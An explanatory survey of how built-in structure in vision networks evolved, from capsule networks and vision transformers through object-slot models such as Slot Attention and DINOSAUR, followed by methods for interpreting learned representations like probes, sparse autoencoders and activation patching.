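The network shrinks sⱼ to a length below one to get the cube capsule's output. It then increases the weight cᵢⱼ of each part whose prediction points the same way as that output, and repeats the calculation, usually three times. If the two faces predict the same pose for the cube, both end up connected to it. A face that belongs to another box predicts a different pose and should lose its connection. The final weights should record which parts belong to which whole.

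The capsule network misclassified 0.25% of the test digits in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, against 0.39% for a convolutional network with over four times as many weights. Trained only on upright digits in different positions, it recognised 79% of slightly rotated, stretched or skewed digits, against 66% for a convolutional network. Some of its internal numbers could also be interpreted. Sabour and colleagues changed one of the 16 numbers in a digit's capsule at a time and used a second network, trained for the purpose, to redraw the digit. One number almost always controlled the width. Others controlled the thickness of the stroke or the length of the tail on a 2, and some controlled mixtures of features. But the network chose its answer by the length of the vector these 16 numbers formed for each digit, so the tests did not explain its decisions.

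Capsules did worse on photographs. An ensemble of seven capsule networks had an error rate of 10.6% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures, about the same as the first convolutional networks tried on it. Sabour and colleagues attributed this partly to backgrounds too varied for the network to model. Routing was also slow. *Fast Dynamic Routing Based on Weighted Kernel Density Estimation* (2018) lists interpretability as an advantage of capsules, but attributes their absence from large tasks such as ImageNet to the computation that routing requires. The best capsule variant later reached about 60% accuracy on ImageNet, when the leading convolutional networks and transformers reached about 90%.

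In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) looked for the tree of parts inside 121 trained variants and did not find it. In a typical network with 16 capsules in each of its first four layers, those in the second and third layers effectively switched between fewer than two parents each. An active capsule's route was nearly fixed, whatever the image showed. Many capsules also stopped working during training, leaving about seven of 16 working in the third layer and six in the fourth. These networks still reached 99.2% accuracy on distorted digits, but their routing weights did not describe the picture, although the design suggests that they do.

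### The vision transformer and the amount of training data

Convolutional networks build locality, the two-dimensional grid and translation equivariance into every layer. In the vision transformer, Dosovitskiy and colleagues removed all three from the attention layers. Apart from the patches and the shared weights, they used knowledge of the grid only when they moved a trained model to larger images and stretched its position embeddings to fit the new grid.

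ViTs needed many training images to outperform convolutional networks, and large ViTs needed many to outperform small ones. Large ViTs did worse than small ones when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, about as well with 14 million, and showed their full advantage only with 303 million. Because these three datasets differ in content as well as size, the researchers also trained models on random subsets of the largest. A small ViT did much worse than a ResNet50 requiring similar computation when both were trained on 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more. The ResNets improved quickly and then levelled off, while the ViTs kept improving. On the full dataset, ViTs needed roughly a quarter to half as much computation as ResNets to reach the same accuracy. Adding convolutional layers at the front helped small ViTs slightly and made no difference to large ones.

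By early 2021, a retuned ViT called DeiT had reached 81.8% accuracy on ImageNet after training only on ImageNet images. How much extra data a transformer needs therefore depends on its training method as well as its architecture, so the earlier numbers don't mark a fixed threshold.

### Locality learned from data

Transformers without built-in locality tend to learn some. In the trained ViT that Dosovitskiy and colleagues examined, neighbouring patches had similar position embeddings, as did patches in the same row or column. Position embeddings designed around the grid brought no improvement, probably because the network had already learned the grid's layout. Each attention layer has several heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. In the lowest layers, some heads drew on most of the image, while others drew only on nearby patches, much as an early convolution does.

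Vision transformers need a lot of data to learn to attend locally. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) measured how far across the image each attention head reached. Large ViTs trained on about 300 million images had local heads in their lowest layers. The output of these heads was more similar to that of a ResNet's early layers than the output of the long-range heads was. The same architectures trained only on ImageNet did not develop local heads and were much less accurate. This suggests that local attention in early layers is useful, but the experiment does not separate its effect from that of everything else the models learn from more data.

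d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *ConViT*, found locality emerging with less data. In a small DeiT trained on ImageNet alone, attention became more local in every layer during the first few passes through the data. It stayed local in the lower layers and spread out again in the upper ones. The disagreement with Raghu and colleagues may come from the smaller model and the different training recipe.

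ConViT itself is a soft version of the convolutional prior. An attention layer with nine heads can reproduce a 3 by 3 convolution if each head looks at one of the nine offsets. d'Ascoli and colleagues started ten of the network's 12 layers close to such an arrangement and gave every head an adjustable gate, g, between zero and one:

attention = (1 − g) × attention by content + g × attention by position

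ConViT's attention layers started out acting like convolutions, and training could keep or abandon that behavior. Trained on a tenth of ImageNet, ConViT reached 59.7% accuracy, against 47.8% for a DeiT of the same size. Trained on all of ImageNet, ConViT reached 82.2% and DeiT 79.1%. The prior helped most when data were scarce, as convolution had, and did not hold the model back on the full dataset.

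The gate also shows how much a head relies on position, though not what content it responds to. d'Ascoli and colleagues point out that this is useful for interpretation. In a smaller ConViT, the gates in layers six to ten fell to about zero, so those layers had practically stopped using position. Some heads in the first five layers kept high values.

Raghu and colleagues also found that the ViT preserved location better than the ResNet, the opposite of what their architectures would suggest. In the last layer of a ViT, the vector for an interior patch was most similar to the part of the image it came from, while the corresponding vectors in a ResNet were similar to a broad area. Much of the difference came from how the networks produce their answers. The ResNet averages all positions before classifying, which encourages every position to carry information about the whole image. The standard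 ViT collects that information in an extra vector, the class token. When the researchers trained a ViT to average its patches instead, it localised much less well. Convolution guarantees a spatial layout in each layer, but the way a network produces its answer can matter more for whether a person can still locate an object from the last layer.

### The argument over innate machinery

While these designs competed, researchers argued about how much structure an AI system should start with. In October 2017 the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness held a debate between LeCun and the psychologist Gary Marcus titled *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?* Marcus proposed ten things that might need to be built in, mostly kinds of representation, and by his account LeCun answered that none of them had to be innate. IEEE Spectrum's *AI and Psychology Researchers Debate the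 Future of Deep Learning* quotes LeCun as wanting "to minimize the amount of innate machinery". Marcus wanted systems to start with what children have, including representations suited to objects and physics. Their positions were closer in practice than they sound, since LeCun had helped establish convolution, one of the field's most successful pieces of innate machinery.

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) disputed DeepMind's claim that its Go program AlphaGo Zero had started "tabula rasa". The program learned without records of human games, but its programmers had supplied the rules, the board's structure, a method for searching possible moves, and convolutional layers. They had also built in the fact that rotating the board does not change a Go position's value, and left this out of the later chess version, where it would be false. Marcus called convolution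 "the prior that has made the field of deep learning work". These examples show that the program had a good deal of built-in structure, but not that it needed that structure. Marcus suspected that DeepMind's earlier, less structured Atari program would have failed at Go, but had no test to cite.

In March 2019, the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton made the opposite case in *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. He said researchers keep choosing knowledge-based methods because they improve results within a typical project, while computation becomes cheaper over a slightly longer period. He recommended that designers stop building in knowledge such as simple ideas about space, objects and symmetries, and build in only methods for discovering such structure.

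The vision transformer appeared the following year, and its designers concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". Their results fit Sutton's argument, but they apply where images are plentiful. In *Bias is the Absence of Data*, Yan (2025) treats a built-in assumption as a substitute for training examples and discusses optical flow, the task of tracking every pixel from one video frame to the next. Real labelled examples of optical flow are scarce, and specialised designs long stayed ahead. A newer system that used networks already trained on large datasets could drop its built-in mechanism for matching pixels, but its error nearly doubled without the built-in process of refining its estimate in steps. A similar dispute over 3D geometry began in 2023.

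Both sides argued about what would make systems capable and hardly discussed whether people could understand them. Sutton's case rests on the claim that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", too complex for designers to write down. If that is also true of a trained network's representation of space, a person who inspects that representation should not expect it to be simple.

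## Object slots as an architectural assumption, 2016 to 2026

The assumption behind object slots is that a scene consists of a few separate things, each of which can have its own record. It is simpler than the capsule network's tree of parts and wholes, and it has lasted better. Psychologists call such a record an object file, and the cracker experiments suggest that infants keep a few of them at a time. From 2016, engineers built networks around similar records and let training determine what each one held.

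### From one object at a time to all at once

Eslami, Heess and colleagues (2016), in *Attend, Infer, Repeat*, built a model that works through a picture one object at a time. At each step it outputs a variable indicating whether there is another object, the object's position and size, and a short code for its appearance. A decoder then draws the object in that place, and training rewards drawings that match the picture. A person inspecting the model knows in advance which numbers give an object's position. However, working one object at a time limits speed and generality. Bock, Schüßler and colleagues (2026) point out in *MUFASA* that such sequential methods scale badly to complex scenes and impose an arbitrary order on the objects.

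*MONet* (Burgess, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) used masks that can follow an object's outline. One network divides the pixels into soft regions, one at a time. A second network compresses each masked region into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. Because the same network processes every region, all the slots have the same format. *Representation Matters* (2020), which tested MONet for robotics with six object slots, explains that the weighted sum of the reconstructions has to match the original picture. IODINE (Klaus Greff and colleagues, 2019) starts with a guess for all the slots together. It decodes the guess into a picture, compares this with the original and corrects the slots, repeating this several times.

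### The Slot Attention algorithm

Decoding a picture in every round takes a lot of computation. In *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) filled all the slots in parallel and decoded only once, at the end. A convolutional network turns the picture into feature vectors x₁ to x_N, one for each position, with position embeddings added. Each of the K slots starts as a random draw from a single normal distribution, whose mean and spread the model learns in training. The draws are random because identical slots would receive identical updates and never separate.

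Each round begins with a score for every pair of feature vector and slot. The learned matrices k, q and v produce keys, queries and values as in a transformer, but here the queries come from the slots:

mᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ) · q(slotⱼ) / √D

D is the number of entries in each key and query. The next step turns the scores for each feature vector into shares that add up to one across the slots:

aᵢⱼ = exp(mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(mᵢₗ)

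In a transformer, the weights for each query add up to one across the inputs, so two queries can draw on the same patch without affecting each other. In Slot Attention, a larger share for one slot leaves less for the others, and this is what "competition" between slots means. The algorithm then divides each slot's shares by their total and uses the results to average the values:

wᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ / Σₙ aₙⱼ

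updateⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ v(xᵢ)

Finally, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that learns how much of an old state to keep, combines the update with the slot's previous contents. A second small network, the MLP, adds a correction:

slotⱼ ← GRU(slotⱼ, updateⱼ)

slotⱼ ← slotⱼ + MLP(slotⱼ)

The algorithm also rescales the vectors at several points, which speeds up training. Every slot goes through the same learned steps, usually for three rounds.

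Suppose a picture has only three patches, two showing a red cube and one a blue ball, and the model has two slots. By chance, slot 1 starts closer to the cube. The scores for slots 1 and 2 are (2, 0) for each cube patch and (0, 2) for the ball patch. Slot 1's share of a cube patch is e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88, which leaves 0.12 for slot 2. For the ball patch, the shares are reversed. Slot 1's shares are therefore 0.88, 0.88 and 0.12, and dividing each by their total, 1.88, gives weights of about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The same calculation for slot 2 gives 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. If the value vector were a single number for redness, 1 for the cube and 0 for the ball, slot 1's update would be 0.94 and slot 2's 0.21.

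The GRU then moves each slot towards its update, which in a trained model usually sharpens the division of patches between slots. If the gap between the scores grew from two to four, slot 1 would have 0.98 of each cube patch, and less than 1% of its next update would come from the ball.

Ordinary attention would give the same weights in this example, because no patch scores high for both slots. If the first cube patch scored (4, 2) instead of (2, 0), slot 2 would draw 47% of its update from that patch under ordinary attention, as much as from the ball. With competition, each patch's shares depend only on the difference between its two scores, so slot 2 would still draw 11% from the first cube patch and 79% from the ball.

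Nothing in these steps refers to objects. In unsupervised training, the only incentive to find them comes from the decoder, which turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask. The masks add up to one at every pixel, and training minimises

loss = ‖x − Σⱼ maskⱼ · pictureⱼ‖²

where x is the original picture. A slot has limited room, and the decoder handles one slot at a time. It is therefore usually cheaper to keep the whole cube in one slot than to put half the cube and half the ball in each. Locatello and colleagues say plainly that the algorithm does not distinguish between grouping by object, by colour and by region. Which one it learns depends on the training task.

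### Scores on simple scenes

The usual score for object-slot models is the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which compares the model's grouping of pixels with the true one. It is 0% for a random grouping and 100% for a perfect one, and researchers normally leave out the background. On CLEVR6, a set of computer-generated scenes with up to six plain shapes, Slot Attention scored 98.8%, the same as IODINE and slightly above MONet's 96.2%. On overlapping flat shapes, Slot Attention scored 91.3%, MONet 90.4% and IODINE 76.7%. Training Slot Attention on CLEVR6 with eight processors took about a day, compared with a week for IODINE.

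Locatello and colleagues also tested variants of the method. A network that mapped the features directly to an ordered list of slots scored only 60.4% on CLEVR6. Removing the learned matrices, the GRU and the rescaling left a version of soft k-means, a standard method for sorting points into clusters, which scored 75.5%. Applying the softmax across the inputs instead of the slots made performance much worse. The full model scored 98.5% on a grey version of CLEVR6, so it was not just grouping by colour. It scored 69.4% on white shapes against a black background, where only outlines were available.

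Because all slots come from the same distribution, they have no fixed order, and a user can add more after training. Models trained with seven slots on scenes of at most six objects still segmented scenes of up to ten objects well when given eleven slots.

The model usually spread the background evenly over all the slots, including those that held objects. When the researchers trained five copies with eleven slots, only one learned to give the background its own slot.

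In a second experiment, the researchers tested what the slots contained by training the model with labels to list each object's shape, material, colour, size and position. Its average precision was 94.3% ignoring position, but fell to 56.0% when the predicted position also had to be within 0.5 units, in a scene about six units wide, and to 10.8% within 0.25 units. Although the labels included no masks, the model's attention masks still matched the objects with an ARI of 78.0%. An object's mask may therefore be a better guide to its location than the position decoded from its slot. Locatello and colleagues suggest using the masks for debugging, but caution that more work is needed before attention can explain a network's predictions.

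### When slots are guaranteed to match objects

Training a model only to redraw pictures does not, in general, guarantee that it will separate them the way a person would, even if it scores highly on one dataset. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. A representation is disentangled if changing one underlying factor, such as a cube's size, changes only one of its entries.

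Suppose two independent factors, size z₁ and hue z₂, follow the same bell curve, centred on zero. One model stores z₁ and z₂, while another stores (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. The second pair has the same distribution as the first, and a decoder that begins by undoing the mixture will produce the same pictures. No amount of unlabelled data can therefore distinguish the two models, even though every change of size alters both numbers in the second.

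The theorem extends this to any d > 1 independent factors with density p(z) = Πᵢ p(zᵢ). Infinitely many one-to-one functions f preserve the distribution of z while having ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere for every i and j, so every new entry depends on every old one. Disentanglement therefore requires a model with an inductive bias that suits the data. The theorem doesn't rule this out in practice, since real pictures have structure that such a model can exploit.

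The researchers then trained more than 12,000 models across six methods and seven datasets. The random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels.

Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, worked out a bias that is sufficient for objects. They suppose that a smooth, invertible function f draws each picture from K groups of numbers, x = f(z₁, …, z_K), with one group for each object. The set of pixels that object k affects is

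Iₖ = {n : ∂fₙ/∂zₖ ≠ 0}

Compositionality requires that no two of these sets overlap, so every pixel depends on at most one object:

Iₖ ∩ Iⱼ = ∅ for k ≠ j

This still allows a single group to describe a cube and a ball together. Irreducibility rules that out by requiring the parts of an object to share information. Let J(S) be the table of how much each pixel in a set S changes when each number in the object's group changes. Its rank counts the independent ways in which those numbers can affect S. For every division of an object's pixels into two parts, S₁ and S₂, irreducibility requires

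rank J(S₁ ∪ S₂) < rank J(S₁) + rank J(S₂)

Suppose four numbers describe a cube: two for position, one for size and one for hue. If all four affect both the left and right halves, each half has rank 4. The whole cube also has rank 4, which is less than the halves' sum of 8, so the condition holds. If one group of eight numbers described a cube and a ball, the two shapes would have rank 4 each and rank 8 together, and the condition would fail.

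Under these conditions, a model with a smooth, invertible encoder and a compositional decoder must place each object in exactly one slot. Any piece of an object shares information with the rest of it, so a slot that fully described pieces of two objects would take up capacity the model needs for the rest of the scene. The model could avoid this only by describing some pixels with several slots, which compositionality forbids. The proof doesn't require objects to occur independently, so coffee cups may appear mostly on tables and still count as separate objects.

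What the theorem guarantees is

inferred slotⱼ = hₖ(zₖ)

where hₖ can be any smooth, invertible function. This helps a person to locate the cube but not to understand its slot, because hₖ may mix size, hue and position across all the entries, much as the disentanglement theorem describes.

Reflections break the conditions because the pixels that show a cube reflected in a polished ball depend on both objects, so Iₖ and Iⱼ overlap. Translucent objects also cause overlap, as do pixels along an edge where one object partly hides another. Slot Attention still works on the shiny metal shapes in CLEVR, so a model can succeed when a condition is broken, but success is no longer guaranteed.

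Popular models also violate the condition that the slots together have no more capacity than the scene needs. Brady and colleagues trained Slot Attention, MONet and a simpler model on pictures of flat shapes, using 16 numbers per slot although each object had only five properties. As the theory predicts, slots matched objects better in models with more accurate reconstructions and more compositional decoders. But the slots also contained information about other objects, which the decoder presumably did not use. A mask can therefore outline a cube cleanly while its slot also contains information about a ball, so masks alone do not reveal this problem.

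*Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) extends the theory by proving that autoencoders meeting certain further conditions will correctly handle new combinations of familiar objects.

### Natural images and DINOSAUR

Photographs were much harder. In *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2022) first tested a strengthened Slot Attention on MOVi-C, simulated scenes containing realistic scanned objects. It scored 43.8% on ARI, matching the score from dividing every image into the same rectangular blocks. On COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, the model's masks did not follow objects at all.

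Their explanation was the training target. A model can quickly reduce its error on pixels by matching colours, and in photographs an object may have many colours and share them with its surroundings. So they kept the slots and changed what the decoder had to reproduce. Their model, DINOSAUR, reconstructs the patch vectors h of DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2:

loss = ‖decoder(slots) − h‖²

DINO's vectors vary less within an object than pixels do, so describing a whole dog in one slot takes less information than describing half a dog and half a sofa. DINOSAUR scored 68.6% on MOVi-C. In 67.2% of COCO photographs, a box around at least one of its masks matched a real object. On average, it found only 31.0% of the objects in a photograph this way.

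Further tests traced DINOSAUR's success to its reconstruction target. Slot Attention produced stripes when it received DINO's vectors as input but reconstructed pixels. A convolutional network trained from scratch to reconstruct DINO's vectors worked about as well as DINOSAUR's usual pretrained encoder, scoring 40.9% ARI on COCO against the usual encoder's 40.5%. Vectors from networks trained with class labels were worse targets than self-supervised ones. Slots provided places for objects, but on natural images the information about what belongs together came largely from features that another network had learned without slots. Clustering DINO's vectors with k-means, without any slots, scored 48.9% ARI on MOVi-C. On mean best overlap (mBO), which measures how closely the best available mask fits each object, k-means scored 38.5% and DINOSAUR 39.1%.

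### Split, merged and duplicate objects

DINOSAUR's results vary with its decoder. One version decodes each slot separately and tends to keep individual objects apart. The other uses a transformer that draws on all the slots together, which produces tighter masks but often puts several related things, such as a group of people, in one slot. The results also depend on which layer supplies the features. In a photograph shown by Bock and colleagues, using features from layer 10 of a ViT puts a dog and a person in one slot, while using those from later layers separates the two but adds noise. SPOT, a successor to DINOSAUR, split the dog's face. MUFASA runs Slot Attention on several layers, matches the slots by how much their masks overlap, and fuses them.

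Users also have to choose the number of slots before training. Different objects share a slot if there are too few, and one object occupies several if there are too many. No single number suits both a photograph of one train and one of a crowded street. Scores can be a misleading guide to this choice. MOVi-E scenes contain 11 to 23 objects, yet DINOSAUR's ARI was higher with 11 slots (79.3%) than with 24 (65.1%), while its mBO was slightly lower (32.7% against 35.5%). ARI penalises split objects heavily and merged objects less.

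*MetaSlot* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lets the number of slots vary from picture to picture. It keeps a codebook of 512 prototypes, which are typical slot vectors collected during training. It runs Slot Attention once and matches each slot to its nearest prototype. If several slots match the same prototype, it keeps only the first. The matched prototypes then become the starting slots for a second run. On COCO, this raised mBO from 27.7% with plain Slot Attention to 29.5%, and ARI from 38.6% to 40.3%.

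A slot's starting prototype also gives some indication of what the slot represents. Slots that started from prototype 268 represented keyboards, and those from prototype 240 represented umbrellas. But the deletion rule cannot distinguish a duplicate slot from a slot for a second umbrella that matches the same prototype.

Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026), in *When Slots Compete*, use location instead of likeness. If p and q are two slots' shares of each patch, their overlap is

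overlap = Σₙ pₙqₙ / Σₙ (pₙ + qₙ − pₙqₙ)

In the three-patch example above, the overlap is 0.12. It would be 0.33 if the two slots shared every patch equally. The method merges the pair with the largest overlap, averaging their vectors weighted by how much of the picture each covers, and repeats this until no pair exceeds a threshold. Two umbrellas in different places stay separate. Adding the procedure to a trained DINOSAUR raised mBO on PASCAL VOC, another photo dataset, from 44.0% to 46.0%, and using it during training raised it to 47.8%. Merging can't separate two objects that already share a slot. Chatzisavvas and colleagues decline to report ARI because merging raised it from 32.2% to 64.1% on MOVi-E, a figure they considered misleading.

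Identical objects are a particular problem in video, where each slot should keep following the same object. In a still image, position embeddings help the model separate two identical spheres, and Slot Attention handled one such case well. When the spheres move past each other, however, their slots may switch spheres between frames. SlotContrast, which Anna Manasyan and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a training objective that makes each slot more similar to itself in the next frame than to any other slot. This discourages switches, but it can help with identical spheres only if the slots also encode each sphere's position or motion.

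### Slots in world models

A world model predicts how a scene will change, so that a robot can compare possible actions before carrying one out. Many recent ones are joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict future representations instead of future pixels. Causal-JEPA (2026) applies this approach to object slots. It hides some slots and predicts their contents from the rest, and also predicts future slots.

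Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Slot-JEPA*, separate what is in a scene from where it is. Their model extracts K slot vectors from some reference frames and then holds them fixed. For each later frame t it computes only masks, which say how much of each slot is present at each patch n:

patchₜₙ ≈ Σₖ maskₜₖₙ · slotₖ

Storing slots and masks is far more compact than storing the patches. Ten frames with 256 patches of 384 numbers each contain 983,040 numbers. Seven slots of 384 numbers each, shared across the ten frames, and their masks for every frame contain 20,608.

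Given an action, Slot-JEPA predicts the next set of masks. It chooses between actions by calculating how far the mass of each predicted mask would have to move to match the masks of a goal picture. An ordinary patch-by-patch comparison gives little guidance when an object is far from its goal, because the predicted and goal masks don't overlap whether the object is five patches away or ten. Slot-JEPA improved planning in six flat simulated environments and four robot-arm tasks.

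Each prediction is a map of the expected location of whatever its slot represents, so a person can inspect it directly. Interpreting the map still requires knowing what the slot represents, and Wen and colleagues warn that it may be several objects, part of one, or background. Because the slot vectors are fixed, the format also has no simple way to represent a cube that stays in place and changes colour. The change would have to appear in the masks, as if one object had replaced another.

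## How methods for reading a network's representations developed, 2016 to 2026

Slots, feature maps and patch vectors are all unlabelled numbers, so researchers need additional tools to find out what a model represents. They developed most of these tools on networks without slots, and many on language models. The probe is the most popular tool and one of the easiest to misinterpret.

### Matching channels to concepts

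Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated a job that researchers had been doing by eye, which was deciding what a single channel of a convolutional network detects. They assembled Broden, a collection of pictures labelled with over a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to lamps and bedrooms. They ran every picture through the network and found, for each channel, the value it exceeded at only 0.5% of all positions. After enlarging each feature map to the size of its picture, they marked the area M above that value and compared it with the area L that carried a given label:

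IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The sums run over the labelled pictures. A channel counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low. If the channel and the concept each cover 100 pixels, an overlap of eight pixels is enough. Other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

"Network Dissection" replaced the 256 channels of one AlexNet layer with 256 random mixtures of them. The mixing was a rotation, which loses no information, so the network would give exactly the same answers if its next step undid the rotation. Yet the number of distinct concepts with a matching channel, or detector, fell by 80%. Two representations can therefore hold the same information and support the same accuracy even if one is much harder for a person to read. The training task also affected how many detectors a network had. Self-supervised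 networks had many texture detectors and few object detectors, and one trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors.

Broden's labels do not distinguish positions such as "left" and "top", so the method would describe a channel as a fur detector even if it responded only to fur on the left of the picture. The method also gives a low score to any channel whose meaning is missing from the labels. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit, and that a match does not show whether removing the unit would affect how the network handles the concept.

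### Probes and control tasks

Dissection misses properties that a network spreads over many channels. In 2016 Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed training a simple classifier on the activity of each layer. Such a linear probe computes

ŷ = Wh + b

where h is the network's activity and ŷ contains a score for each possible answer. Training adjusts only W and b and leaves the network unchanged. A nonlinear probe adds one or more hidden layers. The property can be anything with labels, such as an object's material or whether two patches belong to the same object. If a linear probe succeeds on new examples, some weighted sum of the activity predicts the property.

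A more flexible probe may learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, note that if a representation preserves everything in the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Raw pixels are the extreme case, since a large enough probe trained on them is another vision model.

Hewitt and Liang tested how much a probe could memorise by giving it a second, meaningless task. Their real task was to predict parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can learn this only by memorising words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real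 task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Its extra flexibility added only 0.1 points of accuracy on the real task but made it much better at memorising. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points.

The random-label control is imperfect because a representation that clearly identifies each word also makes random labels easier to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a probing method that scored 74.5% on random labels. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this method would be the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests in the paper indicated the opposite.

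A probe can have high overall accuracy and still be wrong in most of the less common cases. Suppose a probe has to judge whether a red cube is in front of or behind a blue ball, and the cube is in front in 850 of 1,000 test scenes. Always answering "in front" would give 85% accuracy. A probe that gets 900 scenes right has 90% accuracy, but it might be right in 840 of the 850 scenes with the cube in front and only 60 of the 150 with it behind. Averaging the accuracy for the two kinds of scene gives (98.8% + 40%) / 2, or about 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

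Now suppose the same probe scores 89% on raw pixels. The network's processing has added only one point to the probe's accuracy. For a control task, the experimenter could assign a random answer to each combination of cube colour, size and material, keeping the 85 to 15 split. If the probe scores 88% on that task, its selectivity is two points, and most of its success on the real task could come from memorising cubes.

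Even a highly selective probe cannot show that the network uses the property it detects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, therefore recommends using probes to generate hypotheses, then testing them with experiments that change the network's activity.

### Redrawing the picture

Feature inversion shows what a representation retains by turning it back into an image. Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi did this by adjusting an image's pixels until the network's activity matched the representation they wanted to invert. In 2016 Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox trained a second network to reconstruct the image in a single pass.

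Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, applied the idea to vision transformers. They froze an encoder E and used 115,000 photographs to train a reconstructor R that minimises

loss = ‖x − R(E(x))‖²

where x is the original photograph. They compared SigLIP and SigLIP2, which share an architecture. SigLIP learned only to match pictures with text, while SigLIP2 also learned to write captions and predict hidden parts of images. SigLIP2's features gave more faithful reconstructions at all four resolutions tested. The two encoders' training data differed somewhat, but the result suggests that the objective strongly affects how much of a picture survives in the features.

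Allakhverdov and colleagues also looked for a change to the features that would swap red and blue. They fitted one rotation matrix using 1,024 photographs and their colour-swapped copies, then applied it to every patch vector of new photographs. The reconstructor produced images of the new photographs with red and blue exchanged. Information about colour therefore had a simple, consistent form across the image, although no single entry in the vectors represented redness.

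A convincing reconstruction can contain details that the features lack. In another test, a learned linear map altered the features of greyscale photographs, and the reconstructor then produced images with green grass and realistic skin. These colours were plausible guesses based on other photographs. A blurred region may result from a weak reconstructor rather than from missing detail in the features. Like a probe, a reconstruction does not show which details the original network uses.

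### Sparse autoencoders

A probe requires someone to name a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder produces its own list of candidates. Given a patch vector h of 384 numbers, its encoder computes a much longer list z of, say, 3,072 entries. Its decoder then rebuilds h by adding up learned directions, one for each entry, in proportion to the entries' values:

z = ReLU(Wh + b)

loss = ‖h − Dz‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

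ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the columns of D are the directions. The first part of the loss measures the reconstruction error. The second penalises active entries, so that only a few of the 3,072 describe any one patch, and λ sets the balance between the two. Shrinking the entries and lengthening the directions would lower the penalty without making fewer entries active, so designers usually fix each direction's length at one. A popular variant drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries. After training, a person or another model names each entry from the inputs that activate it most.

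An entry that is active for red things may capture only part of how the network represents redness, and other entries may represent it too. Barez and colleagues describe a failure called absorption, in which a specific entry activates in place of a general one. In a language model, an entry for words starting with S may stay inactive for "short" because a separate entry for that word is active instead. In a vision model, an entry for red could fail in the same way on fire engines. In poorly tuned autoencoders, 10% to 50% of the entries almost never activate.

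Autoencoders trained on the same activity from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. Many dictionaries can reconstruct the activity about equally well, so the reconstruction error cannot identify the right one, if there is one. This problem resembles the one in the disentanglement theorem. Barez and colleagues recommend treating the features as one approximate description and testing them by intervention. Deleting a feature should remove the corresponding concept from the model's output, activating it should produce the concept, and neither should change anything else.

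### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means deleting part of a network's activity, and the simplest version sets a channel or a slot to zero. If a probe has found a direction w for a property, amnesic probing removes only the activity along that direction:

h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

Deleting the part of h = (3, 4) that lies along w = (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). If the network then does worse at a task that depends on the property, the deleted activity probably mattered. If it does equally well, the network may be relying on a second copy of the information. Deletion can also remove other information that shares the direction, or leave some information about the property behind.

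Activation patching copies activity between two inputs. Suppose a model gives "red" a probability of 0.9 for a picture of a red cube and 0.1 for the same scene with a green cube. The experimenter runs the green scene again, but overwrites one part of the activity with its values from the red scene. If the probability of "red" rises to 0.7, the recovery rate is

(0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75

The overwritten part of the activity is enough to produce most of the change in the answer. However, the experimenter has to choose which layer and patches to overwrite, and could easily miss the relevant ones. The edit may also create a combination of values that never occurs naturally and change the output by a route the network does not normally use. For comparison, random edits of the same size show how much the output changes when the activity is disturbed in any way.

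### Board games and street maps

Researchers know every possible state of a small artificial world, so they can test whether a network represents all of it. The best-known tests involve language models, which learn from sequences of symbols instead of pictures, but the same problems of interpretation arise in vision.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It learned to continue games with legal moves without receiving a picture or description of the board. Nonlinear probes recovered which squares held black discs, white discs or nothing, while linear probes did poorly. Editing the activity that represented the board could change the model's predicted moves, so the representation had some effect on behaviour.

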